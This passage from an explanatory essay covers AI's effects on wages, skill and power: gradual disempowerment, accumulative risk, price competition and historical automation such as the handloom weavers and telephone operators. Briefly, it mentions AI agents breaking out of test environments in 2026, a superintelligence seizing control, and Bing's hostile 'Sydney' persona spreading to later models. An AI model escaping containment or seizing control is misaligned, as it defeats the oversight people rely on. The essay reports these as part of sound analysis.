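The two sets of worries can lead to opposite remedies. Mills reports that some people want companies to keep their most powerful models for internal use and sell only selected products based on them. That might reduce some dangers of release, but it would also leave the strongest AI with a few very rich firms, which is what critics of concentrated wealth fear most. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

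### Gradual disempowerment

Benton argues about competition, much as Acemoğlu and Schneier do about wages, that companies do harm because the market rewards it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to the loss of human control as a whole. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system rebelling or planning to take power. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people, and AI weakens this reason by reducing that need.

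People do much of the economy's work and buy most of what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at about 60% and consumer spending at about 70%. People can buy a cup of coffee because they earn wages, and because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages too. If AI can do these jobs for less, a firm that keeps its human workers loses business to one that doesn't. Management faces the same pressure, since a company whose directors check every decision may be too slow to compete. As wages shrink, workers have less to spend, and businesses respond less to what they want.

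Lost skill speeds this up. A young translator who expects a machine to match her in five years has little reason to train for ten, and her employer has little reason to pay for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It makes people less able to compete with AI, which encourages firms to replace them sooner.

In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In the paper's simple model, wages rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages today would therefore not refute the argument, but this also makes it hard to say what early evidence would.

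Culture depends on people in a different way, because ideas need people to spread them. A belief that ruins its followers therefore tends to disappear along with them. This has never prevented harmful ideologies, but it has limited how much damage they could do and still survive. AI can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them, and it can be a patient friend or romantic partner to people who lack both. Like Acemoğlu, Kulveit and colleagues worry that manipulation could outpace people's resistance to it. They also worry that ideas could come to spread because they suit machines. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about it went into the training data of later models, and some models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but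 the personality survived partly because machines could reproduce it.

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies with today's rentier states, which live on oil and similar income and can ignore their people. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and automating the police would remove that check. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft laws too complicated for voters or the officials themselves to understand.

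One of these institutions might correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so this would work only as long as the state remained willing to support them. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and publicity to resist the tax, as tobacco companies did to resist regulation.

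This account includes most of the everyday-harms argument but disagrees with it about who ends up with power. Chiang and Acemoğlu expect it to be the owners of AI. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners may lose power too, because those who insist on making decisions themselves will fall behind those who let AI decide. They cite an argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. On this view, making every AI system obey its user would not be enough, since each system could follow instructions while people as a group lost influence.

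The weakest step is from "the state no longer needs its citizens" to "the state no longer serves them". Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and many countries look after retired and disabled people who will never work again. A defender could answer that Norway still needs its workers, and that pensioners are protected by voters who expect to grow old, so neither case tests what happens when a state needs hardly anyone. Rentier states are the best evidence in the paper, but they are only a partial test because they all still employ human soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also all assume technical progress in AI will continue without interruption.

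Predictions of a gradual loss of control also involve guesswork. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will slowly hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most probably between 2030 and 2040. Like Hubinger's 10%, this estimate is a personal belief.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) puts this disagreement in more general terms. A *decisive* existential risk is the possibility of a sudden, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanent decline, such as a superintelligence seizing control. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. A country might survive manipulation, false information,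 surveillance or unemployment separately, but together they could leave it unable to cope with a financial crisis or a cyberattack that it would once have withstood.

Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse. In Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, society breaks down, whereas in the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment scenario, the economy grows and public services improve while people lose influence. Neither fits the usual division between "social" harms, which people can repair, and "existential" ones, which they can't.

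The possibility that everyday harms lead to an existential catastrophe also changes the expected-loss comparison. If later generations count and the everyday harm is a 2% loss lasting one generation, a takeover outweighs it when the takeover is more than 0.018% likely. If the everyday harm also has a 3% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, the break-even probability rises to about 3%. Someone who believes everyday harms carry this risk has a reason to work on wages and manipulation even if they care only about extinction.

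But it is unclear where the 3% would come from. Kasirzadeh explains how small harms could add up but leaves it to other work to locate the critical threshold. Without some idea of that threshold, almost any social problem could be called a contribution to existential risk. The accumulative view gives a good reason to study how the harms interact, but a weak basis for ranking them.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

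Critics often object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, comparing talk of an all-powerful machine to a magician's sleight of hand and saying it helped technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. Price called the editorial close to reckless because the journal dismissed a possible catastrophe without the expertise to rule it out.

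Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

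The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. The rise in the third study was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The three studies had 69 hypotheses between them, so a few would probably look significant by chance without such a correction.

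One result in the second study went the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the third study, which had more participants, those who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference well within what chance would produce. Participants in that study overall rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and about as serious if they happened.

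The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction for a few minutes doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about *Nature*'s concern, which was how governments and researchers spend limited time and money. A minister can be equally concerned about two problems and still have time for only one bill. The studies also took place two years before the incidents and resignations of 2026, when public attention to AI risk surged, as *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes. A proper test of *Nature*'s charge would track laws, budgets and news coverage through such a surge, to see whether work on everyday harms shrank or grew as fear of extinction rose.

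## The case that AI will spread skill and income

Optimists agree that companies build AI to make money, but doubt that the companies can keep much of the value. They expect competition to pass most of it on to customers, and they think software that supplies expertise will most help people who have little. They add that earlier generations feared machines and mass media for similar reasons, and that those fears mostly proved exaggerated.

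### How much innovators keep

A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as profit until rivals copy the method and force it to cut its price. The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus estimates how much American firms gain before that happens in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005). The alchemist of the title expects to grow rich by turning lead into gold, forgetting that gold will be cheap once everybody can make it.

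In a 2004 paper covering 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus concluded that innovators had kept about 2% of the value they created. Nobody can add up the benefits of every invention, so he worked from national statistics. When productivity rises, firms can make the same goods at lower cost. If they keep the savings, profits should climb well above the normal return on capital, and if they pass the savings on, prices should fall instead. Nordhaus found that profits responded very little to rising productivity.

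That figure reflects both the innovator's small initial share and how quickly imitation erodes it. Nordhaus estimated that an innovator keeps about 7% of the gain at first, and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year. If an innovation saves society £100 a year for ever, the innovator gets £7 in the first year, £5.60 in the second and £2.29 in the sixth. If we discount later years at 9%, a rate chosen here for illustration, the innovator's total is 2.2% of the innovation's value.

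AI may not follow this pattern. Nordhaus's 2% is an average for the whole economy, and a few firms kept much more. Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023) note in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and that performance improves with spending, which favours the richest developers. The 2% also leaves out the normal return on capital, and AI needs a great deal of capital. The largest American cloud companies are on track to invest $800 billion in 2026, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), and an ordinary 10% return on that would be $80 billion a year.

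Customers of AI companies can also gain without workers gaining. For example, a company that pays £10 for a program to replace a clerk it paid £100 saves £90, while the clerk loses that income.

### What users say AI is worth to them

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure how much ordinary users gain from generative AI. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up ChatGPT and all similar tools for a month in return for a random payment of between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year.

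The leading AI companies earned about $14 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, so on these figures users receive more than 90% of the combined value. In a similar calculation for 2024, Avinash Collis compared a gain of $97 billion with American revenue of about $7 billion. The gain had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

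Most of this value goes to a minority. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. If every user valued AI at $11, the total would be about $16 billion, close to what the companies collect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income made very little difference to how much people valued AI and a college degree made no significant difference, whereas regular use mattered a lot.

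The survey was hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up, and the revenue figure excludes sales to businesses. Those sales are now very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. More seriously, the method can't distinguish benefit from dependence. Someone who can no longer write a difficult letter unaided will demand more money to give up the software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their total leaves out addiction and lost expertise, two of the harms the critics fear.

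### Falling prices and free models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of using AI to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. That cost fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of its level the year before. The cost of running the newest models stayed flat or rose, because they are larger and reason at greater length. The savings therefore go mainly to buyers who are content with last year's ability.

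In 2026 price cuts reached newer models too. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June at $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. Five weeks later it cut both prices by 80%, and in September it released a successor at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic released a cheaper version of its Opus model the same day. Woolf thinks competition explains much of this, since a programmer can switch models by changing one setting. OpenAI's own chart suggested that Luna at its old price would have been worse value than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

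Phillips reports that one index of what buyers pay per token fell 54% between late May and October. Part of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper models and reusing stored text. Data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showed businesses using more AI in August and September without spending more on it.

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A company gains little from a monopoly that lasts four months. Yet Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, found that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models, and that Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year. Open models seem to hold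 prices down mainly by giving customers an alternative.

That protection could weaken. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a three-month lag for open models in October 2025, and a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills a year later. The measures differ, so they don't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing either. Both compare open models only with models that companies have released, so the true gap is wider if developers keep their strongest models for themselves, as some insiders now propose.

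Cheaper AI can both help and hurt workers. If competition cuts the price of the program in Acemoğlu's example from £98 to £10, it frees another £88 for lower prices or new jobs, but it also gives every other employer a reason to replace a clerk.

### Lending expertise to people who lack it

In a study of about 5,000 customer-support staff, AI helped inexperienced workers most. Brynjolfsson and Unger describe a future in which this effect narrows pay gaps. A new employee with good software can handle cases that used to need an experienced one, so people whom employers once turned away for lack of training or experience could do better-paid work.

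However, a pay gap can also narrow because experts earn less, which leaves novices no better off. Suppose a novice adviser earns £15 an hour and an expert £25, and software lets the novice do the expert's job. The gap closes if the novice's pay rises to £25 or if the expert's falls to £15. Which happens depends largely on demand. If cheaper advice attracts many new customers, firms will need all the advisers they can find, but if it attracts few, they will need fewer advisers and can choose from a much larger pool.

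Critics call this change deskilling. A job that needs less training is easier to get and easier to lose, so the optimists and the critics are often describing the same change as it affects different workers. Brynjolfsson and Unger are optimistic only if employers share the gains, and they call the more unequal futures the path of least resistance.

### Earlier alarms, and AI as a normal technology

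*Robotize this* (Kapanadze, 2026) sets out the historical case. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and the workers whom machines displaced found jobs in factories and services. The shipping container cut the cost of loading a ton of cargo from $5.86 to $0.16, which nearly eliminated dockers' jobs but greatly expanded world trade. In 2013 two Oxford researchers estimated that computers could threaten 47% of American jobs, and Kapanadze complains that the public mistook this estimate of what was technically possible for a forecast of lay-offs.

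Alarms about manipulation have a similar history. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that cinema audiences bought over 50% more popcorn when he flashed messages on the screen too briefly for them to notice. The claim caused an outcry, but he later admitted that he had too little data to support it.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it is a weaker guide to AI than it seems. Farm work shrank over a century, slowly enough that many farmers' children chose other jobs. Earlier machines also left people plenty of mental work to move into, and even then wages did not always keep up.

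In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's economic effects to take decades. Even if new methods are invented quickly, companies still have to build useful products from them and people have to adopt those products. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn readers not to adopt this view merely because one new model disappointed them; by the same reasoning, one brilliant model would not refute it.

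*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, disputes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion but concedes that the essay is probably closer to the truth about how much the labour market will have changed by 2035. The essay's claim that people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs has looked weaker since agents began breaking out of their test environments in 2026.

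Narayanan and Kapoor agree only partly with the optimists. They expect AI, as a normal technology in a capitalist society, to bring the usual drawbacks, including inequality, heavy job losses in some occupations and concentrated power. In one slide, Narayanan tells his audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", which is close to Chiang's view. He adds that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments.

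### Can workers end up worse off in absolute terms?

Workers could fall behind the owners of AI and still live better than before. The economist David Friedman points out that a job at half the pay is no hardship if everything costs a quarter as much. Someone whose weekly wage drops from £600 to £300 could then buy what £1,200 used to buy.

Housing may not get cheaper, though, because AI cannot make more land. If this worker used to spend £200 on rent and £400 on everything else, and the £400 falls to £100 while the rent stays the same, the same life now costs exactly £300, and any rise in rent leaves the worker poorer than before.

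Friedman argues that workers could end up worse off in absolute terms even if they ignored the machines and produced for themselves as their ancestors did. They would still need land and materials, and would have to outbid the machines' owners for them. Suppose a worker with an acre of land can grow 100 sacks of grain a year by hand, and rent takes 40. A machine can use the same acre to produce something worth 300 sacks, such as fuel, and costs 50 sacks to run. Its owner could pay up to 250 sacks in rent, more than the worker's entire harvest.

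| | Rent of an acre | Grown by hand | Left for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 40 sacks | 100 sacks | 60 sacks |
| Machines, with land to spare | 40 sacks | 100 sacks | 60 sacks |
| Machines competing for every acre | 250 sacks | 100 sacks | Nothing, as the worker can't pay the rent |

When there is land to spare, workers can go back to farming the old way. When machines compete for every acre, total output rises, but a worker with only labour to sell is destitute. A worker who owns an acre can let it for 250 sacks and live far better than before. Even if labour earns nothing, anyone who owns more than about 0.29 of an acre still gains. With one acre per person, a 24% tax on the new rents, shared equally, would give everyone the 60 sacks that workers used to earn.

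David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, reached a similar conclusion two centuries ago, in a chapter he added to his *Principles* to correct what he saw as his own error. He imagined a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that he could produce more by feeding horses with the food that supports fifty of them. Replacing those men with horses benefits the farmer but harms the men. Ricardo still didn't want to discourage machinery, partly because he thought such discoveries came gradually.

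Friedman doesn't expect machines to replace everyone soon, and he thinks people might still pay humans for work such as raising children. His argument shows only that workers could become worse off in absolute terms. For that to happen, machines must do nearly all work more cheaply than people, land or materials must be scarce, and most people must own little and receive little from the state. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run businesses will outbid people for necessities, which would require the same conditions.

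### Facts that would embarrass the optimists

If Nordhaus's pattern holds, imitation should halve an AI developer's extra profit from an innovation in about three years. The optimists' case would be much weaker if large profits lasted much longer while open models did the same work, or if companies paid less and less for AI over a long period without cutting their own prices or raising wages. That test is becoming fair, because the economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI's contribution in American productivity figures by March 2026.

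The claim about expertise would be weaker if employers used AI to avoid hiring novices, and there is already some evidence that they do. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a Stanford study in which the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. It also cites research led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh which found that the weakness began earlier, so AI may not be the main cause. If the decline continued through a strong job market, it would be hard to argue that AI was not the main cause.

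One way to test Friedman's argument is to track what an hour's pay buys in housing, food and energy. Optimists could attribute a few bad years to the disruption of people moving between jobs. They would find it much harder to explain a decade in which output grew quickly but people without property could afford less of all three.

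## What earlier automation did to wages and skill

British cotton workers went through something like that bad decade in the early nineteenth century, but it lasted far longer than ten years. Most of them grew poorer while their industry boomed. A century later, machines replaced American telephone operators, yet young women who entered the job market afterwards seem to have found work about as easily as those before them. A model that divides work into tasks helps explain why automation sometimes raises pay and sometimes lowers it.

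### Pay in the task model

Acemoğlu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to either people or machines. They use "displacement" for machines taking over people's tasks and "reinstatement" for the creation of new tasks for people. The savings from automation can also create work, either in the firm's remaining tasks or in other industries.

The effect on average pay follows from the meaning of the labour share. If workers as a group receive 60% of output, each of them receives, on average, 60% of output per worker:

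average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose each worker produces £100,000 a year and the labour share is 60%, so the average wage is £60,000. If the labour share falls to 54%, output per worker must rise by about 11%, to £111,111, just to keep the average wage at £60,000.

If spending is split equally across 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, the labour share is 60%. If machines then take over six of those 60, the share falls to 54%, which might be where that figure comes from.

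| | Labour share | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | £100,000 | £60,000 |
| Machines take six tasks, output rises 5% | 54% | £105,000 | £56,700 |
| Machines take six tasks, output rises 20% | 54% | £120,000 | £64,800 |
| Machines take six tasks, people gain ten new ones, output rises 5% | 58.2% | £105,000 | £61,100 |

Automation that raises output by 5% is the "so-so" kind that Acemoğlu worries about, and it costs the average worker £3,300 a year. Ten new tasks for people would turn that loss into a small gain, even if output rose no further.

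The equation holds by definition, so it can't show what caused a change in pay. It also gives only an average, which doesn't reveal whether programmers' pay doubled while clerks' pay halved. Researchers studying automation therefore have to find out which workers did the tasks that machines took over.

### How much of the change in American wages automation explains

*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) examines how much automation contributed to changes in American wages between 1980 and 2016. It divides workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and compares the change in each group's pay with how much of its work automation had probably taken over. Groups that specialised in routine tasks, in industries that automated quickly, saw their pay fall relative to other groups. These relative losses account for 50%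 to 70% of the change in the American wage structure.

This estimate covers pay gaps between groups. It doesn't mean that automation halved anyone's wages, and it leaves out differences within a group, such as the gap between two graduates of the same age when one owns shares in a software company.

Other economists give more weight to politics. In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality* (2021), Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to the unions, mainly blame high unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and the way governments managed globalisation. Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote in the 2021 version of their study that market power and the decline of unions did not seem to play a major role in wage inequality. Automation and politics are hard to separate as causes, because a firm that faces a weak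 union can automate without sharing the gains.

In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), the Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue for an older explanation, that technology keeps raising the demand for educated workers and pay gaps widen when schools and colleges fail to keep up. In the usual form of this model, as Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) describe it in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, technology makes all workers more productive but helps skilled workers most. They object that the model predicts too much growth in productivity and wages. According to the World Economic Forum (2020), they calculate that it implies productivity growth of about 2% a year since 1963, when the true figure was about 1.2%. It also implies that low-skilled workers' wages, adjusted for prices, should have grown by about 1% a year, but they have fallen since the 1970s. Displacement by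 so-so machines could explain both errors. That is a good reason to include displacement in the model, but it doesn't confirm that the effect is as large as 50% to 70%.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Acemoğlu and Restrepo's finding that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. A falling labour share of income is weaker evidence of automation's effects than estimates like these for a single kind of machine. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share went to housing and higher price mark-ups rather than to productive machinery.

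### The handloom weavers

Cotton workers at first benefited from machines. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 it took 300, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). People still wove by hand, so the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. Thousands of workers, including former spinners, took up the handloom, which they could learn easily and use at home. Between about 1780 and 1800 a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

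The good years ended when pay for weaving began to fall and factories then adopted the power loom. The table gives weekly pay in old pence (240 to the pound).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121d | 124d |
| Average weekly pay of both groups | 200d | 108d |

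The number of weavers grew by almost a third while their pay collapsed, so counting only jobs would have missed the disaster. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that weavers' pay, adjusted for prices, fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of its level in the best years. A parliamentary committee calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds in the years 1818 to 1825. By the 1830s many weavers were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

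The power loom can't explain all of the fall in weavers' pay. Bolton weavers' rates for muslin had been dropping since 1800, when hardly any factory wove by machine, and Britain still had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820. Part of the early decline probably happened because weaving was easy to take up. But the power loom removed any chance that rates would recover. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver in a cottage, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of these looms.

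Many weavers stayed in the trade because they had few alternatives. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and no other local industry was growing fast enough to employ the rest. Some weavers also hated the idea of factory work. The historian E. P. Thompson described how families wove together at home, talked and sang as they worked, and chose when to stop for a meal. In the factory, an employer decided all of that. Acemoglu and Johnson say the machines deskilled weaving, since women and children replaced experienced men, but they also describe handloom weaving as needing no great skill. So the weavers' clearest losses were their income and their independence.

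David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he published the chapter that compares replacing men with machines to replacing them with horses. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers helped to change his mind. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, and in August of that year soldiers violently broke up a huge meeting for political reform in Manchester, where many weavers were angry about their pay. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has found a record of when he changed his view. But he had read a similar argument by the writer John Barton in 1817 and rejected it, which suggests that later events persuaded him.

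Wages did not recover within most weavers' working lives. Real wages across the British economy hardly grew until the 1820s or 1830s and rose steadily only from the later 1830s. Cotton factory workers saw little improvement between about 1820 and 1850. The economic historian Gregory Clark uses a different price index and finds that general wages rose earlier, but his figures don't show that weavers fared any better. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been about 50 before the average British worker was clearly better off.

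Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later improvement partly to reinstatement, as railways and heavy industry created new design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs, especially after 1850. They also credit wider voting rights and stronger unions. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers at first had no legal right to bargain as a group. Because these changes all came in the same decades, the British case can't show how much each contributed.

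### Machine tools and the machinist's skill

The best-known theory of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman, a former metalworker. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that managers under capitalism try to separate the planning of work from its execution. Once a few people do the planning, the firm can hire cheaper workers to follow simple instructions, and those workers have little power to set their own pace. Braverman thought this had already happened in factories and was then happening in offices.

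One of his examples was the numerically controlled machine tool. A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal to shape, and a skilled machinist traditionally guided it by hand, eye and ear. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) describes two ways engineers developed to automate this work after the Second World War. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while the machine recorded his movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from an engineering drawing and wrote them as code. Numerical control was meant to do without the machinist's skill, which record-playback still relied on to make the tape.

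Noble argues that numerical control won partly because managers wanted control of the shop floor. Machinists could quietly limit how fast they worked, and managers had been trying to stop them for decades. In 1946 machinists led the largest strike in General Electric's history, and soon afterwards the company's engineers began a secret project to automate machine tools. The project produced a record-playback system, but visitors showed little interest in it. One said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." Two engineers who had worked on both systems told Noble that managers preferred numerical control because it put them in charge.

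Noble did not think this was the only reason. The US Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 machines in its suppliers' factories. It needed aircraft parts with shapes that record-playback could not produce. His evidence shows that some managers valued control for its own sake, but the Air Force's money might have led to the adoption of numerical control even without them.

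Noble found that on the whole the deskilling of operators had not happened as managers expected, and he criticised Braverman for assuming that managers got what they wanted. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so a firm that put an unskilled person in charge of an expensive machine soon regretted it. Operators also kept slowing the machines, often to 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. At a weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, where the union was strong, operators learned programming and routinely corrected the programs themselves. Managers at a General Electric plant in Massachusetts with the same kind of machines did not allow this.

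Noble returned to the subject in a 1984 book, *Forces of Production*. B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had never seen the new technology succeed without an experienced machinist in control of it. He thought that aerospace was an exception and that 90% of the machines were in small workshops. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, agreed that Noble had overstated the deskilling but corrected Kuttner's figure. A 1983 survey found 60% of the machines in plants with more than 100 employees.

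Case studies by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one. *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills* (Keefe, 1991) used wage surveys to follow 57 machining jobs for 30 years. The average skill level fell by 1% or did not change significantly, depending on the measure. Individual jobs may have become less challenging, as OTA found, but Keefe's result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of skill.

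Workers could still lose their jobs. In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) estimated how exposed each of seven metal industries was to the computerised tools that spread from the 1970s. They based this on each industry's original mix of machines and how quickly foreign makers computerised each type. A 10-percentage-point rise in exposure increased output per worker by about 9% and reduced the number of production workers by about 11%. Employment of college graduates rose by almost a fifth, while employment of people with at most a high-school education fell by between 14% and 21%. The labour share also fell, but that result disappeared when the researchers allowed for imports or for changes in the workforce.

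Non-union jobs declined by about 15%, while the number of union jobs did not change. Unions may have slowed the machines' arrival or bargained for job guarantees. Some workers went back to college, and in the most exposed towns, jobs in other industries made up for those lost in metalworking. The estimates are rough because they come from only seven industries, but they help explain why people disagreed about the machines. Machinists who kept their jobs needed about as much skill as before, but many people without a degree had to find work elsewhere.

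### Did technology raise the demand for skill?

Goldin and Katz's account of the twentieth century seems to contradict Braverman's. In a 1998 study, they found that American factories needed more educated workers as electric motors and continuous production spread in the early decades of the century. Boustan and colleagues explain that electric machinery replaced people who had carried materials around the factory and created skilled work installing and repairing the machines. Schooling expanded quickly enough to meet the demand. The share of Americans who finished high school rose from about one in ten in 1910 to about half by 1940.

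Braverman's answer to statistics of this kind was that young people stayed at school longer partly because employers had no use for them yet, and that employers asked for diplomas to sort applicants, even for jobs a person could learn in weeks. This is a good reason not to treat years of education as a measure of skill at work. But it doesn't easily explain why firms with the newest machinery hired more educated manual workers and paid them more. A firm trying to cut its wage bill would not keep paying extra for a useless diploma.

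The two accounts also differ because Braverman described what happens inside a trade when managers reorganise it, whereas Goldin and Katz measured demand for skill across whole industries. A shoe factory can split a craft into simple operations while a chemical plant in the next town hires technicians. The average level of skill then rises, but the shoemaker is no better off unless he can become a technician. Goldin and Katz therefore have the stronger case about the American economy as a whole, though Braverman's account is a reasonable description of what happened to some workers.

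### The telephone operators

Researchers have to follow individuals to find out whether displaced workers do make such a move. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) follows American telephone operators, most of them young white women born in the United States. In 1920 an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed automatic switches and dial telephones in exchanges that served over half the network.

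Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the local job market. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. In a typical city, the switch reduced the number of young telephone operators by 50% to 80%.

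They then used family trees posted on a genealogy website to follow women from one census to the next, even if they had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, women who had been operators in a city that switched to dial telephones were eight percentage points less likely to be operators than those in other cities, a fall of about a third. Those over 25 were about seven points less likely to be working at all. The women who did have jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have been in. These averages may not show a hard year or two. In a government survey of 78 women who had lost their jobs to dial telephones, only 51 were back in work a year later, and many of those had been unemployed for a time or earned less than before.

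Younger women did better. The change eliminated nearly 2% of the jobs held by young white American-born women, yet Feigenbaum and Gross found that later groups of these women were no less likely to have work. More of them became secretaries or typists, jobs that paid about as well, or waitresses, a job that paid less. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. This is some of the best direct evidence for reinstatement, because few other studies can show that new work employed the people who would have done the old work.

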